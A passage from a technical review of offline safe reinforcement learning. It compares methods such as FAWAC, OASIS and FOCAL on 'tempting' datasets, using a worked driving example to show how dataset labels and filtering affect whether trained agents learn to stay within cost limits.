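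On the six tempting datasets, agents trained with FAWAC stayed within the cost limit in every task. Their averages were close to those of OASIS, with a reward of 0.56 against 0.55 and a cost of 0.46 times the limit against 0.53. The two methods did well on different tasks. FAWAC's reward was 0.57 in Drone-Run, where OASIS had 0.13, and 0.42 in Car-Circle, where OASIS had 0.76. The two papers describe different ways of normalising reward but give identical scores for the older methods, so small differences in reward between FAWAC and OASIS may mean little.

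### Reward above and below the limit

A year before OASIS, *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) classified datasets without referring to the policies that produced them. A dataset is $\epsilon$-reducible if the highest reward among episodes with a cost of at most $\kappa$, minus the highest reward among episodes with a cost of at least $\kappa$, equals $\epsilon$. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) If $\epsilon$ is negative, the highest reward in the data comes from an unsafe episode, and a learner that only maximizes reward is likely to exceed the cost limit. If $\epsilon$ is positive, ordinary offline reinforcement learning may be enough.

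In the transformer paper, Liu and colleagues conjecture that, within one task, a smaller $\epsilon$ makes the problem harder. To test this, they removed the unsafe, high-reward episodes from the training data and trained three algorithms that ignore cost. The agents were much safer than those trained on the full data. This fits the conjecture but doesn't isolate the effect of $\epsilon$, because removing unsafe episodes should make any learner that stays close to its data safer.

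Their own method trains a network to choose actions given a target reward and a target cost. When the two targets conflict, the network learns to imitate the best safe recording. The method met the cost limit in all five of their tasks, but on only one of the six tempting datasets of 2024. This is probably because those datasets contained so few episodes that were both safe and rewarding.

### Tempting policies and tempting recordings

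In 2022, "tempting" described a policy, judged by its expected returns. Koirala and colleagues later used the word for a dataset made up mostly of unsafe episodes with high rewards. To build one, they follow Yao and colleagues' convention and randomly remove 90% of the episodes with a cost between 0 and 30.

Data can fit one meaning without fitting the other. Suppose each recording is a ten-step drive and its rewards and costs are summed without discounting, so that the averages match the returns given earlier for the driver. If 30% of the drives come from the always-fast driver and the rest from the driver that speeds only on open road, the average returns are (23, 1.5). The behaviour policy, taken as a mixture, is then tempting, although about 70% of the recordings are perfectly safe. If instead 55% come from the always-fast driver and 45% from the always-slow one, the average returns are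 (21, 2.75). This mixture isn't tempting, although most of the recordings are unsafe and earn the highest possible reward.

Filtering can even produce tempting data from a safe policy. About a quarter of the best safe driver's ten-step drives have a cost of 2 or more, by chance. If we remove 90% of the other drives, the remaining drives have average returns of about (22.8, 1.9). An agent that imitates them learns tempting behaviour, speeding through 35% of crossings with a cost return of 1.75.

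Luck can also make an unsafe policy look safe. The always-fast driver earns 30 on every ten-step drive, and about 1% of its drives meet at most one crossing, which keeps their cost within the limit. A set of 200 drives has an 88% chance of including at least one such drive. The best safe and unsafe rewards are then both 30, the highest possible, so $\epsilon$ is zero. Although that value suggests a fairly easy problem, an agent that imitates only the safe recordings learns only to drive fast, and its average cost is 5.

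A generator such as OASIS could fail in a similar way. Given a target of high reward and low cost, it might generate a drive on a road with hardly any crossings instead of one in which the driver slows down. This is probably less of a problem in the robot tasks, where the robot's actions largely determine where it goes.

The transformer paper acknowledges that $\epsilon$ can mislead when a favourable start produces a safe, rewarding episode, and its training procedure filters out such outliers. In the DSRL paper, Liu and colleagues tested how much outliers matter by relabelling some high-cost episodes as low-cost and raising their recorded rewards. Several algorithms became much less safe and earned less reward.

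### Later work

The scores above on deliberately tempting data are from 2024, and methods for offline safe reinforcement learning have improved since. Keswani and colleagues reported in November 2026 that their method, FOCAL, met the cost limit in every DSRL task they evaluated. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports better results than earlier methods, especially under strict limits. The standard DSRL datasets mix safe and unsafe recordings, so success on them doesn't show how a method would perform if most of the low-cost episodes were missing. *GAS* (2026) notes that methods based on generative models have trouble finding anything better than the recorded episodes when most of those are poor.

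Researchers still disagree about how to use unsafe episodes in recorded data. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) treats every unsafe episode as equally undesirable, whatever its reward, and trains the agent to avoid it. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that sorting episodes this way often throws away much of the data. It keeps all the safe episodes and shifts their cost labels to the cost limit, so the agent learns from many different ways of being safe.

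Unsafe but rewarding episodes can help teach an agent what to avoid. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) train agents to imitate safe behaviour when the recordings don't include the cost of each step. They use a limited set of high-reward, high-cost episodes as negative examples, alongside a larger unlabelled set that contains both good and bad behaviour. This approach depends on the unlabelled set containing some safe behaviour.

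For each recorded step, FOCAL estimates from the data whether the agent can still avoid every future violation. If so, it raises the reward while staying close to the recorded action. If not, it tries to reduce the violations. It discards recorded actions that look unsafe in states where a safe future was still possible. For a driver that sometimes slows down at crossings, it would discard the fast crossings. With recordings of the always-fast driver, violations would seem unavoidable in every state, because no recorded action leads to a drive without them. FOCAL would then try to reduce the violations, but the data would contain no slow crossings to learn from.
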